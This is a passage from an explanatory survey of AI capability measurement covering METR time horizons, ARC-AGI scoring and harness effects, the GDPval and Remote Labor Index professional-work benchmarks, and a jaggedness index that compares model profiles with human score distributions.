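The method works only if tasks that take people longer are also harder for AI, as they usually are on METR's suite. In the original study, human time explained 83% of the variation in average success rates across tasks. But Nguyen and Fithian found that between 2 and 30 minutes, longer tasks are hardly harder for models than shorter ones. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, though both are tenfold increases and look the same on METR's chart. Nguyen and Fithian's more flexible curve predicted results on unseen tasks better than METR's on all 12 measures they tried. They do not dispute the overall exponential growth in time horizons.

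Tasks of the same length can also differ in how messy they are. Kwa and colleagues scored the longer tasks on 16 features of real work that benchmarks tend to lack, such as changing surroundings, limited resources and mistakes that can't be undone. Each extra feature lowered the models' success rate by about eight percentage points, after allowing for length. The average task had 3.2 of these features and none had more than eight, while writing a good research paper would have between nine and fifteen. Models improved at about the same pace on the more and less messy tasks, which suggests that messiness delays progress without stopping it. However, no task in the suite was as messy as writing a research paper, so the study couldn't test whether this holds for such work.

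Horizons vary widely outside software. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) applied a similar method to nine existing benchmarks. On science questions, competition mathematics and programming, the leading models of the time had horizons of roughly 50 to 200 minutes. Compared with these, horizons were 40 to 100 times shorter on tasks that involve operating a computer through its screen. The designers of one of these tests attributed 75% of failures to inaccurate mouse clicks. People click accurately without effort, so the time they need for a task hardly reflects this difficulty. Conversely, Epoch AI's *Where is my ten minute AGI?* observes that AI can quickly find information in texts that would take most people days to read.

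Horizons were growing at similar rates in most of these fields, though the horizon for Tesla's self-driving system took about 20 months to double. These results are rougher than METR's main series because many of the benchmarks had only estimated human times. For some, METR had only an overall score, so it had to assume how steep the success curve was.

In some fields, a time horizon doesn't make sense. Gemini 1.5 Pro answered 82% of questions correctly about videos shorter than two minutes and 67% about videos of 30 to 60 minutes. If that slow decline continued, its success rate would fall to 50% only for videos more than 1,000 minutes long. Watching more footage takes longer but doesn't necessarily require more steps of reasoning. On a set of freelance programming jobs, o1's success had no significant link to what the jobs paid, though pay should roughly reflect the hours a job takes. Nguyen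 and Fithian also cite Mertens and colleagues (2026), who found that human time poorly predicted AI success on a broad range of economically relevant tasks. Where a task's length is a poor guide to its difficulty, METR suggests that the percentage of tasks completed may be more informative than a time horizon.

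## The ARC-AGI tests, built from puzzles people can solve

METR measures a task's difficulty by how long it takes people, but that is a very poor guide to how hard the puzzles in the ARC-AGI tests are for machines. People can solve these puzzles in minutes with no preparation, yet AI systems failed most of the puzzles in each edition when it came out. The AI researcher François Chollet published the first edition of ARC, short for Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus, in 2019. ARC Prize, a foundation he started with Mike Knoop, has since added two more.

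Chollet (2019), in *On the Measure of Intelligence*, objected to rating machines by their skill at particular tasks, such as board games. He argued that a developer can reach any level of skill with enough training data or built-in knowledge, which hides how well the system would cope with something new. He therefore defined intelligence as how efficiently a system acquires skills. Suppose two programs start with the same knowledge and reach the same strength at an unfamiliar game, one after 100 practice games and the other after a million. A test of skill rates them equally, but on Chollet's definition the first is far more intelligent. His definition also accounts for what a system knew at the start, how wide a range of tasks it can learn, and how much those tasks differ from ones it has already seen.

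*On a measure of intelligence* (2024), a reply written as a dialogue, accepts that learning efficiently is a sign of intelligence but doubts that this is all people ordinarily mean by the word. Someone hiring an experienced surgeon, for example, cares about the surgeon's skill, not how few operations it took to acquire.

### From grids to games

The first two editions use the same kind of puzzle. The solver sees a few pairs of coloured grids, works out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, and applies it to a new grid by drawing the result. In an invented example, each first grid shows several blue outlines on black, some closed and some with a gap. In each second grid, the closed outlines are filled with red and the others stay empty. The new grid has outlines in other shapes and places. Solving it requires only the idea of inside and outside, not schooling.

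ARC-AGI-2, released in March 2025, kept the format but required solvers to combine several rules or apply them in sequence. According to ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), people take about 30 seconds on an average puzzle from the first edition and about 300 seconds on one from the second.

ARC-AGI-3, released in March 2026, replaced the puzzles with games. The player sees a 64 by 64 grid of coloured cells and can press a few keys, undo a move or click on a cell. Nobody explains the rules or the goal, so the player has to discover them by trying things out. One game, tu93, is a maze with guards and moving patrols. Each game has several levels, and later levels combine ideas from earlier ones. The games are turn-based, so quick reactions don't help.

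### What "people can solve it" means

Chollet tied the first edition to people mainly through its design, building the puzzles on knowledge as close as possible to what humans are born with. For ARC-AGI-2, ARC Prize tested more than 400 people who had no training on the puzzles. At least two people solved each puzzle, so the group together could solve 100% of them, though no single person had to. The average test-taker scored about 60%. A system that scored 80% would therefore be well above the average test-taker but still fail a fifth of the puzzles that people had solved.

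For ARC-AGI-3, the foundation brought 486 members of the public to a test centre in San Francisco. They came from a range of occupations, and the foundation did not select them for skill at puzzles. They earned $115 to $140 for a 90-minute session, plus $5 for each game they solved. Ten people tried each game once, without instructions. Staff asked them to finish after 20 minutes, and they had to stop after 30. If fewer than two of the ten completed every level, the game went back to its developer.

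ARC Prize's claim that humans can solve 100% of the games is therefore a condition for including a game, not a finding about human ability. The condition is fairly loose. If only one person in ten could solve a particular game, two or more of its ten testers would still have about a 26% chance of solving it. Many games were easier than that, and six or more people solved them.

### Scoring a system by its moves

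A system's score on ARC-AGI-3 depends on how many actions it takes as well as on how far it gets. For each level, the foundation ranks the people who completed it by their number of actions and takes the middle one as the human baseline, or the slower of the middle two if the number is even. *VISTA* (2026), a paper on a harness for such games, gives the score for a completed level as:

level score = min(1.15, (h / a)²)

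Here h is the human baseline and a is the system's number of actions. Only moves in the game count as actions, so a system can reason for any length of time between them. Because the ratio is squared, a system that needs twice as many actions as the baseline scores 25%, and one that needs ten times as many scores 1%. The limit of 1.15 keeps a lucky shortcut on one level from dominating the result. An unfinished level scores zero.

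Later levels count for more. In a five-level game, level 1 has a weight of 1 and level 5 has a weight of 5. A hypothetical system might perform as follows.

| Level | Weight | Human baseline | System's actions | Level score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 10 | 10 | 100% |
| 2 | 2 | 20 | 16 | 115% (156% without the limit) |
| 3 | 3 | 30 | 60 | 25% |
| 4 | 4 | 40 | 50 | 64% |
| 5 | 5 | 50 | Not finished | 0% |

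The weighted average is (1 × 100 + 2 × 115 + 3 × 25 + 4 × 64 + 5 × 0) / 15, or about 44%, even though the system completed four of the five levels and matched or beat the human baseline on two of them. A game's score can't exceed the weighted share of levels completed, which is 10/15 here. A system that completes every level in as many moves as people therefore scores 100%, and one that needs half as many moves scores no higher.

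The baseline leaves out everyone who failed the level, much as one bar exam comparison left out everyone who failed the exam. If four of ten testers complete the last level, the typical tester scores zero on it, while the baseline comes from one of the four who completed it. This helps explain why OpenAI put the average human tester at 48% on the public games, even though 100% is supposed to represent human performance.

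To save money, ARC Prize also stops a system that has used five times the baseline number of actions on a level. It considers the effect on scores negligible, since a level completed that slowly would earn at most 4%. But systems have to play the levels in order, so one stopped on level 2 of a five-level game also loses its chance at levels 3 to 5, which carry 80% of the score. The rule could therefore matter more for systems that start slowly and then improve.

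The formula captures only part of Chollet's definition, because it counts the experience a system gains during the game but not what it learned beforehand. A model trained on thousands of similar games might need few actions because of that training, which is the problem Chollet warned about.

### How fast the gap closed

The first edition remained unsolved for years. The winner of a 2020 contest solved about 20% of the puzzles by searching through combinations of hand-written operations, and the best contest entry in 2024 solved 53.5%. Language models did badly until developers built ones that reason at length before answering, beginning with OpenAI's o1 and o3.

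The best verified score on ARC-AGI-2 was 3% in May 2025. That December, ARC Prize (2025) reported 37.6% for Claude Opus 4.5 and 54% for a system the company Poetiq built on Gemini 3 Pro. By July 2026, the best verified score was 92.5%.

Scores on ARC-AGI-3 rose faster still. When the test came out in March 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 had the top score, 0.50%. The Decoder's *Even the latest AI models make three systematic reasoning errors* reports that the next models from OpenAI and Anthropic, GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7, also scored below 1%. GPT-5.6 Sol then reached 7.8%. In September, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% in the standard harness and, on the same day, 99.9% in the Provider Adapter, the harness with OpenAI's own memory features.

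Astra in the Provider Adapter beat the human baseline on 96% of levels and used 51.7% fewer actions per level on average, although ARC Prize had expected people to need fewer actions even after AI could finish the games. People were still much cheaper. ARC Prize paid its testers about $13 per game attempted, before bonuses, while Astra's 99.9% run cost $18,817, or about $340 a game if it played each of the 55 games once. Cost has varied widely throughout the series. *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026), a survey of work on the tests, found that systems of similar accuracy differed in efficiency by a factor of more than a thousand.

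The foundation published its next results on 4 December. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) gives these scores for newer models, shown here with the September result.

| Model | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% | Not given |

### One model with two scores

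Astra's two September scores differ by 37 points although they come from the same model, so neither measures the model alone. The standard harness carries forward only the notes a model writes, while the Provider Adapter also keeps its private reasoning. Giving GPT-4.5 a persona changed its win rate in the Turing test by as much. The gap is also larger than the effect of extra thinking. Astra scored 96.7% in the Provider Adapter with its reasoning effort set to "none", compared with 62.7% in the standard harness at maximum effort.

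The standard scores also don't rise steadily with reasoning effort. Astra scored 35.2% with no reasoning, 17.5% with low effort and 38.6% with medium effort. If the harness measured only how well the model learns a game, a little reasoning should not have halved its score. One possible reason for the drop is that a model with no private reasoning has to put its ideas in the notes, where it can read them on the next move, while a model that reasons privately loses whatever it doesn't write down. The standard score would then partly measure how well a model takes notes.

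For a comparison with people, the Provider Adapter seems fairer, because the human testers had no notepad but could remember what they had been thinking one move earlier. The shared standard harness is still better for ranking companies' models, and ARC Prize also thinks that a future AGI should be able to solve the games in it. Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* describes the adapter as proprietary and out of reach for OpenAI's rivals. That may be true of OpenAI's own features, but Gemini scored 97.5% with an adapter, so other companies' models can have one too. The harness also affects the size of a lead. GPT-6.2 Astra is about 20 points ahead of Gemini in the standard harness and 2.5 points ahead with adapters, where both are close to the maximum score.

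A model could use the adapter's features for any long task. A harness written with particular games in mind raises a more serious problem, because the model's score then partly reflects the intelligence of the people who wrote the harness. One from Duke University raised Claude Opus 4.6 from 0% to 97.1% on a version of one game but left it at 0% on another. In March the foundation said that its official leaderboard would use no harness. It now accepts the standard harness and the Provider Adapter but still excludes purpose-built harnesses.

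### Buying a score

ARC Prize kept the scored puzzles of the first two editions secret so that no model could memorise the answers. It now believes leading models got round this protection, whether or not their developers intended it, by training on huge numbers of similar puzzles. A developer can have a model invent puzzles, solve them, check the solutions automatically and learn from the reasoning that worked. After enough rounds, the model will have trained on puzzles like most of the secret ones.

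The evidence for this is suggestive. While solving an ARC-AGI-2 puzzle, Gemini 3 Deep Think wrote that the number 3 meant green and 6 meant magenta. ARC puzzles use this colour code, but the prompt mentioned neither the code nor the test. The model had clearly been trained on ARC data, but we can't tell from this example how much of its score depended on that. If the foundation is right, training had given models skill at a test that was designed to discount skill gained from training.

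ARC-AGI-3 has 25 public games and 110 private games that its designers deliberately made different from the public ones. This makes it harder to prepare a model for the test, but a company could still train one on thousands of invented games with hidden rules. Outsiders would have trouble detecting this if the model's training data were secret.

Some systems score well on the ARC-AGI tests but can do little else. CompressARC, which trains only on the puzzle it is solving, solved about 20 to 34% of ARC-AGI-1, according to ARC Prize. In *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching*, Case and Danger describe a program that uses no neural network and scored 13.33% on the public puzzles of ARC-AGI-2, at a cost of $0.000035 per puzzle. Two versions of GPT-5 scored about 10% and 18%, though possibly on different puzzles. Case and Danger's program can't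 write an essay or translate a letter, so similar ARC scores don't mean similar overall ability.

The contest that ended in December 2026 had more striking examples, from systems built specially for the tests under tight limits on computing power. The winner's press release, *Österreichische KI-Forschungsinitiative gewinnt internationalen KI ARC Prize* (2026), reports that Yi-Chia Chen's system solved 91.25% of the ARC-AGI-2 puzzles without internet access. On ARC-AGI-3, Faisal gives 72.56% for the winning entry from Tufa Labs, slightly more than GPT-6.2 Astra's 70.3% in the standard harness. This comparison is rough because the contest has its own private games, and it gives no reason to think the Tufa Labs entry could rival Astra at legal research or programming.

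### Tasks chosen because machines fail them

*ARC Prize 2025* (2026), the foundation's technical report, describes every version of ARC as "easy for humans, hard for AI". Testing AI on tasks that people find easy is a good way to find its weaknesses. In the spring of 2026, models that wrote professional software could not work out the rules of a simple game, and an average over many benchmarks would have hidden that.

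The same selection makes the score useless as an estimate of overall ability. Suppose there are 1,000 kinds of task, a system matches people on 900 of them, and someone builds a test from the other 100. The system scores 0%. If it then masters those 100 and improves at nothing else, its score rises to 100%, while the share of all tasks on which it matches people rises only from 90% to 100%. A test made only of long mental multiplication would underrate people in the same way. Astra's rise on ARC-AGI-3 was similarly out of proportion to its gains elsewhere. On Epoch's index, it was only four or five points ahead of Claude Fable 5, released three months earlier.

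A narrow choice of tasks also raises the question of whether a test measures what it is meant to (its construct validity). *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026), a paper on how to settle claims about AGI, warns that a definition tied to one class of abstract puzzle may only measure aptitude for those puzzles. *PotARCin* (2026) similarly cautions that a system may produce the correct grid in the first edition without having learned a rule it can reuse on closely related problems, and the usual score does not show whether it has learned one.

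### Saturation and the claim of AGI

OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, states that the model "saturates ARC-AGI-3" with a score of 99.9%. This fairly describes the adapter result, since the test has almost no room left to show improvement. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, went further at the launch, where, according to Live Science, he said he expected people to look back on this period, and perhaps on this model, as the moment AGI was created.

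ARC Prize calls Astra a step change in capability and a sign of progress towards generalisation, but does not claim that it is AGI. The foundation defines AGI as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can. When ARC-AGI-3 came out, it said that saturating the test would not prove that a system had this ability. The test's games have fixed rules and definite goals, unlike much of the real world. Most also take people only a few minutes, so they don't test lasting memory.

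The result does refute the narrower claim that language models cannot learn the rules of an unfamiliar game without instructions. In March, a sceptic could have cited scores below 1% as evidence for that claim. Six months later, a model learned the rules in fewer moves than the typical person who succeeded.

The foundation plans to release ARC-AGI-4 in early 2027 and to test whether AI can come up with new ideas instead of applying known ones. It may be hard to find tasks of this kind that ordinary people can do easily. Without such tasks, a low score would no longer show that a machine lacks something most people have.

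Brockman's suggestion also has to fit OpenAI's own definition of AGI, which concerns economically valuable work. EconoTimes' *GPT-6 Astra Scores 62.7% and 99.9%* (2026) points out that neither score settles whether Astra meets that definition.

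## Paid work judged against professionals

The idea of rating machines by paid work is older than the ARC tests. In 2005 Nils Nilsson, an early leader of AI research, proposed an "employment test", which measures progress towards human-level AI by the share of paid human jobs that machines can do acceptably. In lecture slides, he presented it alongside the Turing test and listed sample jobs, including receptionist, financial examiner, computer programmer and housekeeping cleaner.

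Two tests from autumn 2025 compared AI with professionals on real assignments, and their results look contradictory. On OpenAI's GDPval, the best model at launch matched or beat the professional in nearly half of all comparisons. On the Remote Labor Index, from the Center for AI Safety and Scale AI, the best system matched or beat the professional on 2.5% of projects.

### GDPval

For *GDPval*, Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues (2025) started with the nine sectors that each contribute more than 5% of US gross domestic product. From each sector they chose the mostly digital occupations with the highest total pay, counting an occupation as mostly digital if at least 60% of its tasks involve a computer. The resulting 44 occupations together earn about $3 trillion a year. The team's 2026 conference poster lists them by sector, and the table shows some of them.

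| Sector | Some of the occupations |
|---|---|
| Professional services | Software developers, lawyers, accountants |
| Healthcare | Registered nurses, nurse practitioners, medical secretaries |
| Finance | Financial analysts, personal financial advisers, customer service staff |
| Information | Journalists, editors, film and video editors |
| Manufacturing | Mechanical engineers, industrial engineers, shipping clerks |
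| Government | Social workers, compliance officers, police supervisors |
| Real estate | Estate agents, concierges, rental clerks |
| Retail trade | Pharmacists, private detectives, shop supervisors |
| Wholesale trade | Sales managers, order clerks |

Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience wrote the tasks based on their own work. Each task includes a request, usually with reference files, and a professional's finished work. In one, a concierge at a private golf club in Hawaii has to turn a list of steps and some screenshots into a printable guide to booking the club's guest houses. Other experts reviewed every task at least three times. The full set has 1,320 tasks, but the published results come from a subset of 220, five for each occupation.

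To grade a model, a professional from the same occupation reads the request and ranks the model's work against the human's without being told which is which. Graders took an average of 109 minutes to do this the first time they saw a task. The grading was not perfectly blind, since Grok sometimes referred to itself by name.

The usual score is "wins plus ties", the share of comparisons in which the grader preferred the model's work to the professional's or thought them equally good. Claude Opus 4.1 led at launch with 47.6%. GPT-5 scored 38.8%, according to CoinGeek. Patwardhan and colleagues found that GPT-5 was stronger on accuracy and Claude on layout and appearance, so a client who cares mainly about correct figures might have ranked GPT-5 higher.

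The poster gives roughly 74% for the top model by 2026 and treats 50% as parity. But 50% is slightly below parity, because ties count in the AI's favour. If the AI and the professionals were equally good and graders called a fifth of comparisons ties, each side would win 40% and the AI would score 60%.

OpenAI has since built a second version with longer projects in consulting, finance and design. IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra scored 6.2 percentage points higher on this version than GPT-6 Astra. The article gives neither model's score, so it can't show how they compare with professionals.

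### The Remote Labor Index

For *Remote Labor Index* (2025), Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues collected most of their projects by buying finished work from freelancers on Upwork. The 240 projects cover 23 kinds of work, such as architecture, product design, animation, audio production and data analysis. Each includes the original brief, the files needed to do the job, and what the freelancer delivered. The median project took the freelancer 11.5 hours and cost $200. A few very large ones raise the averages to 28.9 hours and $633.

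For each project, three evaluators compare the AI's work with the freelancer's. They decide by majority vote whether the AI's work satisfies the brief at least as well and whether a reasonable client would accept it. The automation rate is the share of projects that pass.

At launch, the best system, an AI agent called Manus, scored 2.5%. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* gives later scores of 6.3% for GPT-5.5, 8.3% for Claude Opus 4.8 and 15.8% for Claude Fable 5. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 464*, dates the rise to July 2026 and puts the top score at 16.1%.

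Scale Labs' *Remote Labor Index (RLI)* leaderboard has no confidence intervals, and the early scores rest on very few successes. Of the 240 projects, a score of 2.5% represents six, and Fable 5's 15.8% represents 38. Allowing for chance, Fable 5's true rate could be anywhere from about 12% to 21%, but the improvement since launch is far too large to be luck.

Some of that improvement may come from the harness. At launch, each system could spend up to $30 on a project. In the 2026 tests the limit was $50, or $150 for Fable 5, and a second AI agent criticised the work until it approved the result or the money ran out. The agents could also work for up to 24 hours and use more than 30 professional programs. The Center for AI Safety did not publish results for the new models without this help, so readers cannot tell how much of the gain came from the harness.

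### The same model on both tests

| | GDPval, wins plus ties | Remote Labor Index, automation rate |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 39% | 1.7% |
| Best at launch, autumn 2025 | 47.6% (Claude Opus 4.1) | 2.5% (Manus) |
| Best reported before summer 2026 | About 74% | 4.2% (Claude Opus 4.6) |

GPT-5 scored 23 times as high on GDPval as on the Remote Labor Index, so the choice of test affected scores far more than the choice of model did.

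GDPval's data suggest that satisfying a client is not harder than winning a comparison. Patwardhan and colleagues showed other professionals the work on which GPT-5 had lost and asked how bad it was. About 29% of the ratings were "bad" or "catastrophic", about 48% were acceptable but weaker than the human's work, and 23% put GPT-5's work ahead after all. GPT-5 lost about 61% of its comparisons, so by these ratings its work was unfit for use in about 18% of all cases (61% × 29%). If the work that won or tied was also usable, a client would have accepted around 82% of it. Judging GDPval by acceptability alone would therefore have widened the gap between it and the Remote Labor Index. The Remote Labor Index is stricter than that, since the work must also match the freelancer's, but most of the gap probably comes from the work itself.

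GDPval and the Remote Labor Index differ partly in how many parts of a job have to be right. At least three quarters of GDPval's published tasks call for no more than one file. Remote Labor Index projects often call for several, which have to agree with each other. One architecture project called for a floor plan with measurements, furniture options and photorealistic pictures of a redesigned bathroom. If an AI system has a 50% chance of getting each part of a job right, and the parts are independent, it will succeed at half of all one-part jobs but only 0.5⁵, or about 3%, of five-part jobs. Real parts aren't independent, but the example shows how the same skill can produce such different scores.

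File formats matter too. Much of GDPval consists of documents, slides and spreadsheets, though it includes some video, audio and engineering drawings. The Remote Labor Index has far more design, 3D modelling and video. At its launch, 17.6% of the AI systems' deliverables had corrupted or unusable files and 35.7% were incomplete, including videos that lasted eight seconds instead of eight minutes. The systems succeeded mostly in audio, images, report writing and data visualisation. They also had trouble checking their own work in specialised programs. For the bathroom project, GPT-5.5 delivered an attractive picture from an image generator, but the 3D model it supposedly showed was a crude, untextured shape, which an evaluator could discover only by opening the model.

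The length of the work explains less than one might expect. The median task in GDPval's published subset takes a professional five hours, less than half as long as the median freelance project in the Remote Labor Index, and models won less often on GDPval's longer tasks. But the Center for AI Safety found that success on the Remote Labor Index did not fall as projects got longer, so METR's method of rating models by human working time fits these projects poorly. Models could not do some jobs that are quick for a professional, such as transcribing music, but finished some coding jobs that would take a person hours.

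GDPval's requests are also unusually complete. When Patwardhan and colleagues cut them to 42% of their length, leaving out details such as where to find a figure in the files, GPT-5 did worse. Freelance briefs may be somewhat less explicit, though Mazeika and colleagues also made sure that each brief and its files contained enough information to do the job. Neither test includes a client who answers questions or changes their mind. Brand and Burnham (2026), in *What do "economic value" benchmarks tell us?*, expect progress on such tests to go along with real usefulness, but they argue that the tasks are too self-contained for high scores to imply that AI could do a whole digital job.

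Finally, the two benchmarks sample different labour markets. GDPval favours occupations with large total pay, most of them held by employees, while the Remote Labor Index covers work that people buy by the project. In *GDPx*, Kan, Megalaa and Patel (2026) reject sampling by share of the economy and concentrate on fields where they expect advanced AI to earn the most, such as chip design, cybersecurity and quantitative trading. The best model scored 12% on their tasks in November 2026. These percentages apply only to each benchmark's own tasks and are not estimates of the share of all paid work that AI can do.

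### Winning half the comparisons

Suppose a model reaches 50% on GDPval. An employer can't simply hand it half the work, because nobody knows in advance which half it will do well. Someone has to read everything. Patwardhan and colleagues estimate the average time per task when a professional tries the model once, checks the result and redoes the work if it isn't good enough:

time = M + R + (1 − w) × H

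M is the time the model takes, R is the time a professional needs to review the result, H is the time the professional would need to do the task alone, and w is the model's win rate. In the data, H averaged 404 minutes and R averaged 109. GPT-5 took about 4.5 minutes, which is 90 times faster than a professional, not counting review. With w at 0.39, the formula gives about 360 minutes, only 11% less than the professional would need alone.

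At a win rate of 50%, the professional would still spend about 316 minutes, or more than five hours, on a task that used to take less than seven. The AI would help, but the employer would still need the worker. The model starts to save time at a win rate of about 28%, when the time it saves on the work equals the time spent on reviews. That threshold depends on how long checking takes compared with doing the task. If a reviewer could check the work in ten minutes, a model with a win rate of 5% would be worth trying. If checking took as long as doing the task, even a perfect model would save no time unless people trusted it enough to skip the check.

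The formula assumes that a professional redoes every piece of work that loses the comparison, including the many that were acceptable, which is too harsh on the AI. It also leaves out the cost of serious mistakes, which makes it too generous. Patwardhan and colleagues acknowledge this second limitation.

A hypothetical example shows how much those mistakes can matter. A firm has 100 tasks. Paying a person to do one would cost $361 and reviewing one costs $86, both averages from GDPval's data. The firm's AI system costs $1 a task and matches or beats a professional on 70 of them. If the 30 losses are as severe as GPT-5's were, about 21 are still usable, eight are useless and one is catastrophic, such as a wrong diagnosis or advice to commit fraud. Staff notice and redo the useless ones, but without a proper review the catastrophic one reaches a client and costs $50,000.

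| How the firm does the work | Expected cost of 100 tasks |
|---|---|
| People do everything | $36,100 |
| AI, no review | $53,000 |
| AI, reviewers catch every serious failure | $11,900 |
| AI, reviewers miss one serious failure in five | $21,900 |

The AI has the same 70% score in all three of its rows. Without a review, it costs the firm more than people would, although it fails catastrophically only once in 100 tasks. With a review, it saves money. But if a catastrophic failure cost $200,000 and reviewers still missed one in five of them, the total cost would rise to about $51,900 and people would be cheaper. The example favours people by assuming that they never make such mistakes.

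It is uncertain whether reviewers would catch the failures. When two experts graded the same GDPval work, they agreed 71% of the time, with half credit when only one of them called a tie. That is modest, since random verdicts would agree at least half the time under most assumptions. Some of the disagreement must be about taste, which matters less for safety than a missed error. Disagreement also pulls win rates towards 50%, as careless judging does in conversation tests, which makes a weak model look better than it is.

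Agreement on the Remote Labor Index was much higher, at 94.4%, but two evaluators who each passed a random 3% of projects would also agree about 94% of the time, because they would both reject nearly everything. Mazeika and colleagues therefore had good reason to audit the work their evaluators had marked as successful. The evaluators spent an average of 11.4 minutes on each project, and the researchers expect agreement to fall as the AI systems' work becomes more complex.

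An automated reviewer would be cheaper than human reviewers, but so far it is a poor substitute for them. The Center for AI Safety adjusted an AI judge until it matched human verdicts on older models. The judge then passed 17.9% of GPT-5.5's projects, nearly three times the share that human reviewers passed. It still ranked the models in roughly the right order, so it could help a developer choose between them. But a firm that relied on it to check work would send clients a lot of bad work.

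### From tasks to jobs

GDPval and the Remote Labor Index supply three things that Nilsson's purpose requires beyond a list of jobs: actual work, a baseline from people paid to do it, and a rule for deciding what is good enough. They also record what the work cost. But both count tasks or projects, while Nilsson wanted to count jobs. GDPval's published subset covers 208 of the 1,470 occupational tasks that the researchers used for comparison, or 14%. It leaves out work that depends on talking to colleagues, on the employer's own software or on unwritten knowledge, all of which are part of a lawyer's job. Both tests exclude physical work, so neither includes Nilsson's housekeeping cleaner.

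Even a share of jobs would depend on how someone counted them. Manus completed 2.5% of the freelance projects but only 1.2% of them by value ($1,720 of $143,991), because it succeeded mostly at cheap ones. Nilsson's measure has the same problem. A machine that could do a hundred rare jobs would rank above one that could do only the most common job if the measure counted occupations, but below it if the measure counted workers.

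## Profiles set against the spread of human scores

A capability profile gives a machine a separate score for each ability, so it shows which abilities the machine lacks, unlike the share of tasks or jobs it can do. In early 2026, two overlapping teams at Google DeepMind proposed ways to compare such profiles with human scores. The January proposal measured how far a model is from the human average on each task and how much that distance varies between tasks. The March proposal would give each system a percentile for each of ten mental abilities.

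*Characterizing Model Jaggedness Supports Safety and Usability* (Morris, Altman and colleagues, 2026) defines jaggedness by comparison with people. (Meredith Ringel Morris also led the 2023 paper on levels of AGI.) Nobody is equally good at everything, so a model counts as jagged only if its strengths and weaknesses differ markedly from the usual human pattern.

The roboticist Hans Moravec observed in 1988 that AI could be superhuman at some tasks and struggle with others that seem basic. He found that reasoning needed little computation compared with perception. Language models turned out to be uneven in other ways. In 2020, GPT-3 could pick up complex language tasks from a few examples but was unreliable at simple arithmetic. Fabrizio Dell'Acqua and colleagues called this unevenness "jaggedness" in a 2023 study of knowledge workers. They found that how hard a task seems to people doesn't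 predict whether AI can do it. If that is right, a model's success at hard tasks doesn't guarantee that it will succeed at easy ones.

### Distances from the human average

To put different tasks on one scale, Morris and colleagues express each result as a number of human standard deviations above or below the human mean:

distance = (model's score − human mean) / human standard deviation

They cut off any distance beyond a limit, which is 3 in their example. A model 5 standard deviations above the mean therefore gets +3, and one 5 below gets −3. The jaggedness index is the standard deviation of a model's distances across all the tasks:

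index = √(average of (distance − mean distance)²)

Their worked example uses the AIME mathematics competition and the first edition of ARC-AGI.

| | Human mean | Human standard deviation | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Gemini 3 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2025 score, out of 15 | 6.24 | 3.5 | 13.20 | 14.25 |
| ARC-AGI-1 score | 64.2% | 22.8% | 41% | 75% |
| AIME distance | | | +1.99 | +2.29 |
| ARC-AGI-1 distance | | | −1.02 | +0.47 |
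| Mean distance | | | 0.49 | 1.38 |
| Jaggedness index | | | 1.50 | 0.91 |

With only two tasks, the index is half the gap between the distances. For Gemini 2.5 Pro, that is (1.99 + 1.02) / 2, or 1.50. Morris and colleagues conclude that Gemini became both more capable and smoother, because it improved more at visual reasoning than at mathematics. They use the numbers to illustrate the method and don't endorse these two tests.

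Part of the fall in the index comes from the ceiling of the mathematics test. Full marks on the AIME are only 2.50 standard deviations above the mean, so Gemini 2.5 Pro could gain at most 0.51 there, compared with 2.59 on ARC-AGI-1. A model that improved greatly at both skills would therefore have had a lower index whether or not its abilities had become more even. A model with full marks on both tests would still have an index of 0.47, because a perfect ARC-AGI-1 score is only 1.57 standard deviations above the mean.

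The choice of tasks also affects the index. If testers added nine more mathematics tests and Gemini 2.5 Pro got +1.99 on each, its index would drop from 1.50 to 0.86 although the model had not changed. The index also doesn't measure the level of ability. A model 2 standard deviations below people at everything would score a perfect 0, and Gemini could have lowered its index by getting worse at mathematics.

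A low index is not necessarily good either. Morris and colleagues suggest that a jagged system might use a superhuman skill dangerously because it lacks common sense, but might be less able to act alone because it needs people to fill the gaps in its abilities. They also expect jagged systems to help workers more often than replace them, and smoother systems to replace workers quickly once they become cheap enough. Testing these hypotheses would require profiles of many real systems.

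### Two groups behind one index

Students are invited to take the American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME) if they do well in an earlier contest. Morris and colleagues call this group "expert", but they describe the ARC-AGI-1 average, which they took from a 2024 study by LeGris and colleagues, simply as human. Gemini 2.5 Pro therefore scored near the top of a select group in mathematics but below the average of an apparently much less select group on puzzles.

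Subtracting one distance from the other treats the two groups as interchangeable. Suppose an average person from the puzzle study took the AIME and got one question right out of 15. Their distances would be 0 on the puzzles and −1.50 on the AIME, for a jaggedness index of 0.75, compared with 0.91 for Gemini 3 Pro. By the paper's definition, the typical person should have a smooth profile, so most of this jaggedness would come from the mismatch between the groups.

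Using ordinary adults for both tests would also change Gemini 2.5 Pro's result. If adults averaged 1 on the AIME with a standard deviation of 1.5, Gemini would be about 8 standard deviations above them. The limit would reduce that to 3, and Gemini's index would rise from 1.50 to 2.01.

Morris and colleagues accept either the general population or experts as a baseline, depending on the purpose. Someone assessing the risk of cyberattacks, for example, would want a comparison with expert programmers. Varying the baseline is reasonable for a single skill, but an index that combines skills needs the same group for every skill, or at least groups selected to the same degree.

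The paper also converts the distances into ranks, placing Gemini 2.5 Pro in about the top 3% of experts at mathematics and the bottom 16% of people at visual reasoning. The conversion assumes human scores follow a bell curve. On ARC-AGI-1, a bell curve with this mean and spread would put nearly 6% of people above 100%, so ranks calculated this way are unreliable near the top.

### What the limit hides

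Some limit on the distances is hard to avoid. If no person can do a task at all, every human score is zero, so the standard deviation is zero and the formula divides by zero. Even when the standard deviation is above zero, one very large distance could outweigh all the others.

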